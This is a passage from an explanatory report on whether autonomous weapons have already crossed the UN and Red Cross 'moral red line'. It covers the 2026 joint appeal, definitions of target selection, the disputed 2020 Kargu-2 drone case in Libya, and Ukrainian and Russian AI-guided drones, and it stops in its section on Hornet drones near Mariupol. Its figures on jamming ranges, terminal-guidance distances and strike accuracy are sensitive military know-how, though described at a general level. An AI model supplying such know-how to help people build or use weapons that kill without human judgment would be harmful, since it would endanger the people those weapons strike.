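# The claim that autonomous weapons have already crossed the "moral red line" named by the UN and the Red Cross in August 2026

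## The appeal of August 2026 and the reply that the line has been crossed

An autonomous weapon system, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Opponents call such weapons killer robots. Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss whether to limit them by treaty under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement whose protocols ban or restrict particular arms, such as blinding lasers. For most of that time the discussion was about weapons that armies might one day field, but by the summer of 2026 people were arguing about what armies had already done with them.

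On 25 August 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, published a joint appeal. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", which they identified as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". Experts replied that machines already select and strike targets in current wars, the Los Angeles Times reported that month.

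The two positions may not contradict each other. The ICRC agrees that weapons which select and strike targets exist and that armies use them. The open questions are whether any of those targets have been people, and whether a machine or a soldier picked them. Much of the disagreement comes from writers using the words "select", "target" and "autonomous" for quite different machines.

### The wording of the appeal

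The appeal is about a page long and addressed to states. Guterres and Spoljaric say that weapon technology has advanced "at record speed", that the gap between what the technology can do and what the rules constrain has widened since 2023, and that a race toward greater autonomy in weapons is well underway. They describe "the development and use" of autonomous weapons as a further escalation, so they assume that someone is using them, but they name no country, weapon or attack. They also do not say outright that no machine has yet picked out a person and struck, though the phrase "dangerously close" implies that this line has not yet been crossed.

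The UN and the Red Cross wrote that negotiations on a legally binding treaty "must begin now" and that the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 was the best occasion to decide on them. They expected that without a treaty, the protections of international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, would erode and it would become harder to establish who is responsible for errors and breaches. The Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026) pointed out that the appeal "stops short of calling for a blanket ban" on autonomous weapons.

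Guterres and Spoljaric also write that scientists and engineers in the field have themselves raised the alarm, and that states cannot stay passive when the architects of a technology call for limits. Some of those architects see the danger and keep building. Oleksiy Babenko, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, told a gathering of arms makers in Kyiv that robots might kill us in 50 years but that the Russians would do it in one. The Wall Street Journal reported the remark in a June 2026 article, which is reproduced in the blog post *AI in warfare* (2026). A government at war may well find Babenko's argument more pressing than the appeal's.

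In their first joint appeal, in October 2023, almost three years before the August 2026 warning, Guterres and Spoljaric described the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as a moral line that nobody should cross, as UN News (2023) reported. They added that international law should prohibit "machines with the power and discretion to take lives without human involvement". Guterres later repeated the idea in his own report, and the Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* quotes his phrase, "a moral line that must not be crossed".

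The phrase "dangerously close" made Guterres and Spoljaric's appeal more urgent, but it also gave them a factual claim to defend, which they had not had in 2023. Anyone with good evidence that a machine picked out a soldier and killed him can dispute that claim by citing the place and date. Such evidence could not disprove the statement that the line "must not be crossed", because that is a demand.

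The timetable slipped too. According to UN Geneva's *UN chief, Red Cross renew call for rules on autonomous weapons*, the first appeal called on states to negotiate a binding instrument by 2026. In August of that year, the two leaders asked states to start negotiating and set no date for finishing. The new appeal also omits the 2023 sentence about machines with the power and discretion to take lives. It calls instead for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" without specifying what they should be.

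Guterres's own position is stricter than the joint text. Mélanie Régimbal, who heads the Geneva branch of the UN's disarmament office, restated it at that day's press briefing, telling reporters that he wants international law to prohibit any machine that can "select or engage targets" and kill people while no human controls or judges what it does. He calls such machines politically unacceptable and morally repugnant. The word "or" is important because of how these weapons work.

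### What people mean by "already"

Several writers besides the experts in the Los Angeles Times have said that the time for warnings is over, though their claims differ.

The international lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) comes closest to answering the appeal directly in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*. The week before states met in Geneva that November, he wrote that autonomous weapons had already killed soldiers in eastern Ukraine and, in July 2026, three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. He described the attack on the soldiers, the earlier of the two, as lethal targeting without human intervention. If he is right about either case, the event that Guterres and Spoljaric feared has happened.

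Semafor also stated without qualification in July, a month before the appeal, that fully autonomous weapons "are already in use". It based this on a hedged claim, that Ukraine had "reportedly" killed Russian soldiers with AI-powered drones as early as 2024. Both claims go back to a test that became public only in June 2026, and several outlets repeating the same report do not provide separate pieces of evidence.

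Other versions of the claim are weaker than their headlines. Rebecca Gordon, writing for TomDispatch, declares that time has run out and names Russia, the United States and Israel among the countries deploying such weapons. But she calls the weapons "close-to-completely" autonomous and says that artificial intelligence serves to "effectively" remove human decisions from the chain of steps that ends in a killing. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, opens with the magazine's statement that AI is already killing people because armies use it to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight". Minimal oversight may be a scandal, and in a given case it may amount to none, but it is a different charge from the one Castellanos-Jankiewicz makes. It requires evidence of, for example, how long an officer looked at a proposed target,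 rather than what a drone's software did after launch.

Scientific American's editorial *We Cannot Cede Control of Weapons to Artificial Intelligence* combined the two charges in one sentence. It said that these weapons "aren't even a future problem anymore" and cited reports of fully autonomous drones in Ukraine, as well as Lavender, an AI-powered database that Israel's army uses to track and target members of Hamas. A drone that attacks on its own and a database that supplies names to officers raise some of the same worries, but only the drone applies force.

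The claim also predates the August 2026 appeal, and even the first joint appeal by more than a year. The computer scientist Russell (2022) wrote in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that weapons able to attack objects and people without further human intervention "exist now", and that some current conflicts already involved them. But "objects and people" is a broad phrase, and most of his statement would hold for a weapon that had only ever struck radar stations.

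The ICRC itself has written much the same. Its June 2026 paper *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, meant to persuade governments, has a section headed "Autonomous weapons are here – and spreading fast". It calls the weapons "already a reality" and says the question is no longer whether armies will use them. Two months later the ICRC's president signed the appeal, which treated the red line as not yet crossed. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, combined the two positions on the day of the appeal. He told reporters that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield", according to Al-Monitor (2026), which added that experts knew of no confirmed use directly against people.

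The ICRC's position is consistent. It holds that autonomous weapons exist and that armies use them, but that armies must not take the further step of using them against people. The reply that "autonomous weapons are already here" repeats what the ICRC published in June and does not contradict the appeal. To contradict it, a critic has to show that a machine selected human beings and attacked them.

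Press summaries tend to lose the distinction between coming close to the red line and crossing it. The line introducing *The United Nations aims to curb ‘killer robots’* (Mathis, 2026), published on 19 November, describes autonomous weapons as "crossing a moral red line". It keeps the quotation marks but omits the words "dangerously close".

### Selecting and engaging a target

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive 3000.09 defines them almost identically, as weapon systems that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further intervention by an operator. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon is autonomous even if an operator watches it and could stop it, so long as it needs no further input to attack.

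"Select" is the harder word because it suggests deliberation, but a weapon can select a target without any. A person switches the weapon on or launches it. Its sensors, perhaps a camera, a radar or a heat detector, take readings of whatever is in front of them. Software compares the readings with a stored description of a type of target, such as a vehicle's outline, the signal of an enemy radar, or the shape and warmth of a human body. The ICRC calls this description a target profile. If the match is close enough, the weapon attacks. In systems that use machine learning, this means the match scores above a threshold that an engineer or commander set beforehand.

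People wrote or trained the profile, chose the area and decided when to launch, but no person chose this particular truck or man. For that reason the ICRC stresses that whoever uses such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when and where.

One could object that artillery crews rarely pick out individuals either, and nobody calls a howitzer autonomous. But a shell comes down roughly where the crew aimed it, whoever is there, and the crew can reason about that before firing. With an autonomous weapon, the place and moment of the attack depend on what passes before the sensors and how the software classifies it, so the crew has to predict how a classifier will behave in conditions they cannot see. This difference matters less when the area is small, the flight lasts two minutes and only enemy soldiers are there. The commander's choice of area then comes close to a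 choice of target, which it does not if the weapon searches a town for an hour. States have never agreed where between those cases human control ends, though they have spent much of the Geneva talks trying.

Guterres and Spoljaric are worried about weapons that sense and sort targets, and increasingly about those that do so with software that, as Gisel said at the briefing, operators may find harder to understand and anticipate. Read literally, though, both definitions could even cover an anti-personnel landmine, which a soldier arms and which then explodes under whoever steps on it. The red line would then have been crossed generations ago, which is clearly not what Guterres and Spoljaric mean.

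### Four ways to divide the work

Most confusion in the debate comes from treating quite different ways of dividing work between soldier and machine as one thing. Four of these ways cover nearly everything that people have called an autonomous weapon in current wars.

In remote piloting, a person makes all the choices. For example, a soldier sees a truck through a small drone's camera and flies the drone into it by radio. People loosely call the drone a robot because it has no crew, but Russell does not count such drones as autonomous weapons because humans pilot them. Ludwig (2026), replying in the magazine Truthout to the appeal, likewise contrasts remotely piloted drones with drones that find their own targets.

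With terminal guidance, the pilot finds a target, such as a truck, and marks it on the screen, and software then holds the drone on course for the last stretch of the flight. Armies want this mainly because jamming cuts the radio link just when the drone gets close. InDepthNews' *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control* describes drones that continue to their target after losing contact with the operator. By then nobody can correct or stop the attack, which is a real loss of control, but a human picked the target. The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and terminal guidance that stays on the marked target fits that definition.

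With autonomous selection within an area, the crew draws a box on a map and launches the drone, which picks its own target from whatever inside the box fits its profile. Most of the present argument relies on a Ukrainian test from around the middle of 2024, described in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Drones in what the report called "Terminator mode" are said to have killed Russian soldiers without human oversight, though the journal adds "if confirmed". A loitering munition is a drone that carries a warhead, can search or wait over an area, and destroys itself in the attack. It may select a target in this way or circle until an operator chooses one, so the model of a weapon seldom shows how a particular crew used it on a particular day.

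Targeting software reverses these roles, with the machine proposing targets and people carrying out the strikes. Lavender is the best-known example. An undated article in The Gazette describes American software that analyses large amounts of battlefield data and selects targets, while humans must still confirm the decision to strike. Neither the ICRC's definition nor the Pentagon's covers such a system, since it applies no force. The wording of the red line is less clear. In military usage, "targeting" covers the whole process of finding, choosing and attacking, and if an officer approves every name on a list without looking into any of them, the machine could fairly be said to have selected the targets. Gordon's "effectively" relies on that possibility. The case against targeting software then depends on how people behaved when they approved the targets, which outsiders can rarely observe.

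Read strictly, Régimbal's phrase "select or engage" would cover terminal guidance, where software engages a target that a person selected, and perhaps also software that selects people whom soldiers then attack. The red line would then have been crossed long ago on almost any account of the war in Ukraine. But at the same briefing Régimbal also spoke of weapons that "select and engage" targets, and Gisel defined them with "and", as the ICRC and the Pentagon do. One "or" in a spoken statement is too little to base a policy on. If the definition uses "and", autonomous selection within an area is the only one of the four arrangements that plainly meets it.

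### Missiles, vehicles and people

Navies crossed the line between human and machine selection of targets decades ago, and hardly anyone objected. A missile that skims the sea toward a ship leaves the crew only seconds to react. Close-in guns such as the American Phalanx, in service since about 1980, can therefore search, track and fire without a further order once the crew has set them to do so. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters report in The Standard, gives anti-missile systems on warships as its example of fully autonomous weapons already in use. Russell calls such defences autonomous but not lethal, because their targets are missiles.

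The dispute is therefore about weapons that target people, and the Pentagon's directive also treats these differently from weapons that target equipment. It requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but exempts certain defensive systems supervised by an operator, provided they select and engage equipment rather than people. It contains no general ban on autonomous weapons that attack people. By the time of the appeal, the Pentagon was revising its policy, according to *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan, 2026), which described machines that pick out individual targets as the step after automated missile defence.

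Crewed vehicles are an awkward case between missiles and people. According to the Gazette's article, autonomous drones in Ukraine find and attack tanks and equipment without human involvement, "not people". But a drone that targets the outline of a tank will usually kill the crew inside, and their families may see little difference. The distinction matters to lawyers because the software was searching for a military object, which is much easier to recognise than a person's status, and because the vehicle is a lawful target in most circumstances, whoever is driving. People are lawful targets only under conditions that can change within a minute. Gisel reminded reporters that combatants are protected from attack from the moment they surrender or are wounded.

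The ICRC draws its own line more precisely than the joint appeal does. It wants states to prohibit only those autonomous weapons that pose an unacceptable risk of violating humanitarian law, and it names two types, unpredictable weapons and those that "target humans directly". It would permit all others, with limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. This proposal would allow a ship's anti-missile gun, and might allow a drone that hunts tanks if its operators confined it to a small area and a short time.

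Unpredictable weapons are those whose effects the user cannot adequately foresee. The ICRC is most worried about non-deterministic AI, which may respond differently to the same input, and about systems whose operators cannot explain why one object triggered an attack and another did not. This prohibition applies regardless of the intended target. It would cover a drone intended only for vehicles if nobody could say with confidence what the drone would identify as a vehicle.

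An anti-personnel autonomous weapon, one that applies force directly to people, may by contrast be perfectly predictable. An example would be a gun on a border fence that fires at any warm, upright shape inside a marked strip. The ICRC would still prohibit it, and the red line in the appeal matches this prohibition rather than the one on unpredictable weapons. The prohibition applies regardless of how well the weapon works or whether it kills soldiers or civilians, so an attack that killed only enemy infantry could still cross the line.

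Not everyone accepts that there is a moral line at that point. Semafor mentions a roboticist who argues that machines would kill more selectively than frightened soldiers do, and a philosopher who argued that robots could spare young men and women the moral burden of war. The ICRC answers that the most technologically sophisticated wars of recent years have brought civilians widespread and indiscriminate devastation. That is a fair reply to weapons makers who promise cleaner war, but it barely weakens the roboticist's argument. People still approved most of the strikes in those wars, so the devastation doesn't show what machines would do alone.

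The stronger reply is that handing life-and-death decisions to a machine is wrong in itself. The ICRC holds this view, and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation quoted by InDepthNews, argues that autonomous targeting can "erase the individual behind the data". On this view, a weapon that made fewer mistakes than any soldier would still wrong the people it killed, because nobody had considered them before they died. A critic can answer that a gunner shelling a trench considers nobody either. Philosophers have not settled the point, and Guterres and Spoljaric do not argue it. They assume the act is wrong and warn that it is close to happening.

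No treaty in force specifically forbids a weapon from selecting and killing people by itself. Humanitarian law already restricts how armies may use autonomous weapons, as it does any weapon, so using them to attack civilians is unlawful. But states have not yet written any rules specifically for autonomous weapons, so a drone that selected and killed only enemy soldiers by itself would not break one.

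## Libya, 2020: the first reported attack, and why it was never settled

At the end of May 2021, several news outlets reported that a drone in Libya might have hunted soldiers the year before without a human directing it. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers there, then added "if confirmed". This was the first widely reported case of its kind, and people still cite it. The stories were all based on a short passage in a UN document that had been public since March.

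### What the UN panel wrote

From April 2019, forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar tried to take Tripoli from Libya's UN-recognised government. Turkey armed the government despite a UN embargo. In late March 2020 the government's forces went on the offensive, and by early June they had pushed Haftar's men away from the capital. The following March, the United Nations (2021) published a report covering these months by a Panel of Experts, independent investigators who examine breaches of the embargo for the Security Council.

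In a 548-page report, the panel discussed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone made by the state-owned company STM, in only one paragraph, apart from a table entry and a one-page annex. It wrote that larger armed drones, "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and Haftar's retreating troops, as had other types of loitering munition. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator, which gave them "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

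The passage is less definite than the headlines suggested. The "or" leaves open which aircraft attacked whom, and the larger drones, such as the Bayraktar TB-2, have pilots on the ground. The targets included both vehicles and people. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have one, and a weapon can have a "capability" without using it. However, "programmed" suggests that somebody had set these drones up to attack on their own, so readers understandably took the passage to mean that they did.

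The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 killed anyone. The next paragraph of its report mentions "significant casualties", but these are losses of the Pantsir S-1, the vehicle-mounted air defence system discussed in the preceding sentence. James Vincent of The Verge took them to be losses among Haftar's forces, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* for the ICRC's online casebook. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), the fullest review of the case, also treats the phrase as a hint that people died. Weeks of drone attacks on retreating troops probably did kill people, but that doesn't show which weapon killed them or who was controlling it.

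The panel also gave no date for any attack. Press accounts usually put the attack in March 2020, when the offensive began, and WRVO (2021), a public radio station, wrote of "a March 2020 skirmish". In its table of embargo breaches, the panel dated its identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May, though the drones may have arrived well before that. It described a long retreat under repeated attack, so an investigator checking the claim would have no day, place or victim to start from.

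The panel cited its sources for the whole section in one footnote, attached to the heading. It listed confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, two think-tank papers, the panel's own analysis and social media commentary. Outsiders cannot tell which of these, if any, supported the sentence about programming. When the story broke, the UN declined to comment, according to a New York Times article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

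The panel's job was to show who had broken the arms embargo, which helps explain why its account is so thin. For that, it only had to show that Turkey had sent the drone, whether or not a soldier in Libya had then flown it by hand. The panel also complained that Turkey had not answered its enquiries about arms shipments in any detail.

The same table also lists the Israeli Harpy, another loitering munition. It dates from the 1980s, can circle for up to nine hours and dives on enemy radars when it detects their signals. Bode and Watts note that people often describe it as an autonomous weapon. The panel wrote that what it called "lethal autonomous weapons systems" helped defeat the Pantsirs, which carry radars. Some of what it wrote about autonomy could therefore conceivably describe a weapon that homes in on radar signals. But Bode and Watts also report that government forces hit a Pantsir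 with a Kargu-2, so this is only a possibility.

### What the maker said before and after

The Kargu-2 is a 7 kg quadcopter that flies for about half an hour and has a range of 10 km. The Turkish military has used it since 2018. In a promotional video that year, STM advertised "both autonomous and manual modes" and the ability to "fire-and-forget" once someone had entered the target's coordinates. The video appeared to show the drone's software identifying a parked pick-up truck, which the drone then struck. Elsewhere the company described onboard machine learning that could respond to fixed or moving targets, "i.e. vehicle, person etc."

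These boasts do not quite amount to the panel's "fire, forget and find". A soldier who types in coordinates has chosen the place. Software that follows a moving person might be picking that person out of a crowd, or it might be providing terminal guidance, which means following someone an operator marked a moment earlier.

After the UN report became news, STM changed how it described the drone. Its brochure now said that the operator carried out the whole strike and that only navigation was fully autonomous. STM's chief executive said that the drone could not select a target and attack "unless an operator pushes the button", and a spokesperson called the information in the UN report "speculative, unverified". Bode and Watts think STM most likely changed its language without changing the drone. They point out that the company still advertised automatic target recognition. The chief executive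 also said that the drone's AI helped to tell humans from animals and vehicles. If so, the software could already recognise targets, and only the requirement that somebody press a button kept it from attacking them.

Turkish military sources gave a slightly different denial. They told Al-Monitor, for *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021), that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya several times, but that nobody had allowed them to select and hit targets using AI. The drones flew themselves to the target area, the sources said, and operators on the ground then decided whether to strike. Their account would fit a drone with an autonomous attack mode that crews left off, whereas STM maintained that the drone had no such mode.

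İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, said in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that an attack of this kind was impossible because the Turkish armed forces have a clear system for issuing the final order. His argument applies only if the crews followed Turkish procedure, and the panel did not say whether Turks or Libyans were operating the drones.

None of these sources was disinterested. STM had reason to exaggerate the drone's independence while it was seeking buyers, and to play it down once the press was writing about killer robots. The soldiers spoke anonymously about operations that broke an embargo. But their account is still the only one that describes step by step what the crews did, and nobody has produced evidence against it.

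### How specialists read the passage

Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher on drones and unconventional weapons, was one of the first to write about the passage. He said the panel "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets in the attack. But he was more careful than many who quoted him. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he said that nobody knew whether the drone had attacked people autonomously, only that it could. He thought the one real question was whether a Kargu-2 operator had decided to use the autonomous mode against humans.

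Kallenborn also explained why this would matter even though the Harpy had been around for decades. He told Live Science, in *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, that autonomous weapons incorporating AI were the potentially new development. A Harpy will not mistake a child walking down the street for its target, because the child isn't carrying a powerful radar, but a drone that recognises people through a camera might.

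Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, was more sceptical. He accepted that the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously but said "we don't necessarily know if it was". He added that the same fighting involved howitzers and long-range missiles, so even a confirmed death would be hard to attribute to one weapon.

*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), called it "impossible to say" whether the world had crossed the threshold. If the drones could tell many kinds of target apart, most definitions of an autonomous weapon would cover them. If they merely locked on to something in the camera's view and followed it, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. The institute guessed that they fell somewhere between the two, partly because they probably could not set priorities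 or apply the laws of war. That standard is more demanding than the ICRC's definition, under which a drone that found and struck a truck by itself would be autonomous even if it could not apply the laws of war.

Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor then at Exeter, thought the argument about the first death was misguided. In the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), he accepted that STM had designed the drone to select and attack people. He worried that its camera might not detect when retreating troops were wounded or trying to surrender. A commander who knows this and launches the drone anyway might in effect be ordering that nobody be spared, which is already illegal.

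Nasu nevertheless did not think the law required a human to judge each target at the moment of attack. A commander could comply with the law by confining the drone to a place without civilians and taking the other precautions. On this view, the autonomous targeting of people, which Guterres and Spoljaric later treated as the red line, need not be banned in itself. Nasu's objection applies to any drone that cannot recognise surrender, whether or not it was the first to kill.

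### Why capability does not prove the mode

"The Kargu-2 used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually," Kallenborn told The Verge. Someone on the ground would see a quadcopter circle and dive, and the drone's camera would show a truck getting larger until the picture stopped, whether a pilot was steering or the software had chosen the truck.

An attack leaves little trace of whether a soldier looked at the drone's picture and sent a command or the drone struck without one. Control station logs, recordings of the radio traffic or honest testimony from the crew could show which happened, but the army that launched the drone usually controls all of these and has little reason to share them.

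Wreckage can sometimes indicate which mode a weapon was used in, as in the Zaporizhzhia attack of July 2026. It is less helpful when a drone carries the equipment for both modes, especially after the warhead has exploded. UNIDIR warned that even examining a weapon's insides will not always show what it can do, let alone what it did on a particular flight. An intact Kargu-2 with target recognition software in its memory would confirm STM's old advertising but would not answer Kallenborn's question about the operator.

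STM's descriptions of the Kargu are no better a guide to its autonomy now than they were in 2021. In July 2025, the company called a new version, which homes in on radio signals, "fully autonomous". In a field test, this version located a hostile drone pilot, but the same announcement said that the final dive took place "under operator control". STM's *KARGU and ALPAGU Head to Europe* (2026) announced the Kargu's first European export, to a country in both NATO and the EU, so more armies will soon be able to choose how to use the drone.

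### How people cite the case now

Later research has neither confirmed nor refuted the claim. Two years later, Bode and Watts reviewed the UN report, STM's marketing and the denials, and concluded that it "remains unclear" whether anyone had used the drone in an autonomous mode. Careful writers still qualify the claim. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) wrote in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that Haftar's opponents had "reportedly" used the Kargu-2 in autonomous attack mode, and Rešlová writes that an autonomous weapon "might have been deployed".

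Others have presented the reported autonomous attack as fact and added details. According to Corvinak's *Lethal autonomy* (2025), an article on a Hungarian website, a "system error" led the drone to identify targets in a populated area and attack, in one of the first lethal attacks by an autonomous drone without human intervention. The panel's passage on the Kargu-2 mentions neither an error nor a populated area, and Bode and Watts found that loitering munitions did not appear to have been used in populated areas in Libya.

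In 2026, the writers who said most firmly that autonomous weapons had killed people relied on evidence from Ukraine rather than Libya. The experts who in August of that year knew of no confirmed use against people evidently did not count Libya.

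## Drones in Ukraine that finish an attack without their pilot

One morning in 2025, a Ukrainian pilot who goes by Lipa flew a small quadcopter, the Bumblebee, toward some warehouses near the Russian border where an enemy drone team seemed to have moved in. Russian jammers had already stopped two attempts with ordinary drones. Lipa's navigator checked the picture against a map and agreed they had the right building. Lipa locked on and flicked a switch. The drone lost its radio link on the way down but still hit the wall. C. J. Chivers reported the attack in The New York Times article *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025), which a wiki reproduces at length under the title *Ukranian Drones*.

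Ukrainian crews and manufacturers have described their methods to reporters in detail, whereas nobody could establish what the crews in Libya had done. The Ukrainians mostly describe terminal guidance, as in Lipa's attack.

### Why jamming spread autonomy

A small attack drone usually sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands the same way. A jammer blocks both signals with radio noise. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach only 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. A drone can therefore cross kilometres of open country and lose contact with its pilot just before it hits. Hills and buildings can also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes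 bring down Ukrainian drones.

Even when the link works, the video can reach the pilot two or three seconds late, which makes a moving truck very hard to hit. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones usually succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time.

To get around jamming, some units fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and others let software fly the final stretch. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot called Mex describes a 20-kilometre strike on what looked like a Russian tank and says that without the extra guidance "we simply could not hit it". *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that short-range quadcopters got such software on a large scale in 2025, and that the fixed-wing drones that attack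 supply roads far behind the front followed in 2026.

### From the camera image to the hit

The Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics makes a module called Underdog that other manufacturers attach to their drones. The pilot flies by hand until the target is in view, moves a square cursor over it and selects "pixel lock". The software then follows the object from one camera image to the next and steers the drone toward it. In a similar module from another Ukrainian firm, The Fourth Law, one algorithm tracks the object, a second flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the object's outline as it moves.

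The software doesn't need to identify an object to follow it this way. During a field test that The New York Times describes, the pilot turned the drone around and the cursor showed that he could lock onto the van he was sitting in.

After the drone locks on to a target, the pilot can still call off the attack for as long as he has a radio link. In that test he twice let the drone dive at a car and took back control at the last moment, which he could do because nobody was jamming the link. At the front, where the link can be jammed, the lock may well be the last decision a person makes. Early Underdog modules could fly the last 400 metres without the pilot, and by the summer of 2025 they could fly the last 2,000. At 70 miles an hour, about the top speed of these quadcopters, that raises the flight time after the lock from 13 seconds to just over a minute, which is long enough for an ambulance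 to pull up beside a targeted truck or for soldiers to raise their hands in surrender.

Finding a target by its class is a different task, for which engineers train software on many images to label what the camera sees, such as a truck, a tank or a person. The Ukrainian ZIR kit detects targets by itself from a kilometre away, and its categories include infantry, artillery and civilian cars. The Bumblebee's software draws green squares around soldiers, bunkers and vehicles, often before the pilot has noticed them.

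If the pilot then has to choose one of the squares, a person still selects the target, though the software has influenced where the pilot looks. If the drone attacks whatever best fits the label, the software has selected the target. Both kinds of drone can use the same recognition software.

Some Ukrainian weapons already select targets by type. The company X-Drone supplies software that guides a long-range drone to a place such as a seaport, where it searches for the kind of warship or fuel tank that engineers trained it to find. People have chosen the port and the type of target, and a fuel tank cannot move or surrender. But X-Drone's founder also told Chivers that the company's quadcopters can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human involved. He said a pilot can call off an attack that the software has chosen, but if the link fails, the drones could find and attack targets on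 their own. Chivers wrote that it was not clear whether this was happening yet.

### How many there are and how often they hit

According to CSIS, Ukraine's forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half of one percent of the nearly two million drones the country built that year. The figures for 2025 are much larger and come mostly from manufacturers. NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 Underdog modules by the end of the year, The New York Times reported, and X-Drone's founder claimed more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. The Bumblebee, from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, had made over 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, according to a sales pamphlet.

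Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, fixed-wing drones from the same venture, in the three months before September 2026, according to 24 Канал's *ЗСУ масовано запускають мілдстрайк Hornet по росіянах* (2026). The channel took the figure from the defence publication Janes, which got it from an unnamed Ukrainian defence source.

These counts don't show how many attacks software finished, because a pilot with an Underdog can still fly by hand to the end. Chivers wrote that, at the end of 2025, drones under full human control were far more common and caused most battlefield wounds. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, by then Ukraine's former defence minister, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 percent, but that figure includes drones of every kind.

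The reported gain in accuracy depends on how skilled the pilots are to begin with. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises accuracy from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, which Breaking Defense (2025) described as a "three- or four-fold" improvement. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, reports a rise from 30–50 percent to about 80 percent. His starting range matches what CSIS was told about highly skilled pilots, so the software may improve their accuracy less than it does that of beginners.

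Definitions of a hit also vary. According to the Bumblebee pamphlet, over 70 percent of attacks end in direct hits, while the crews in the CSIS study were satisfied with a strike within a "reasonable radius". None of these accounts comes from a neutral tester, and technicians in one Ukrainian brigade told Chivers that AI-guided weapons tend to be less accurate than those under skilled human control. Still, armies keep buying the modules, which they would be unlikely to do if the drones missed as often as before.

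Part of this growth is in drones that attack other drones rather than people. Varenikova (2026) reported in the New York Times that Ukrainian interceptor drones made dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Russia's Shahed-type attack drones between November 2025 and June 2026. Nobody is aboard a Shahed, so these interceptors are more like a warship's missile defences than a killer robot.

Most of the evidence about Russia's drones comes from wreckage. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes both sides adding limited machine learning to their drones as a step toward more capable systems. Russia has since put civilian Nvidia computers into several types of strike weapon that use machine vision, according to Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026). Katola's *A Russian drone chose its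 own target and killed three* (2026) reports that investigators found one of these computers in the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026.

Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, identified 705 components relevant to AI in Russian unmanned systems, more than half of them from American companies. This count does not show how many Russian drones can find or follow a target.

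Bondar also concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the parts an operator would need to control one, but did find a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The lack of a control radio is good evidence that nobody steered the final dive, but it doesn't show that the drone picked its target, because a drone without a radio can also fly to stored coordinates. Bondar's evidence that V2Us pick their own targets is their behavior over the battlefield, where they appeared to select targets independently and coordinate in groups using visual markings. If Bondar is right, the V2U goes beyond terminal guidance and selects its own targets within an area. A year earlier, Bondar had written that full autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield".

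### The Hornets around Mariupol

On 30 June 2026, Cory Alpert wrote in a Straits Times commentary, *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine*, that Ukraine had reportedly struck many targets in Russian-occupied Mariupol that month with autonomous Hornet drones. Alpert wrote that the drones locked on to targets and cut supply routes "all without human intervention". If that were right, machines would have been selecting targets along a busy road for weeks, including some with people inside.

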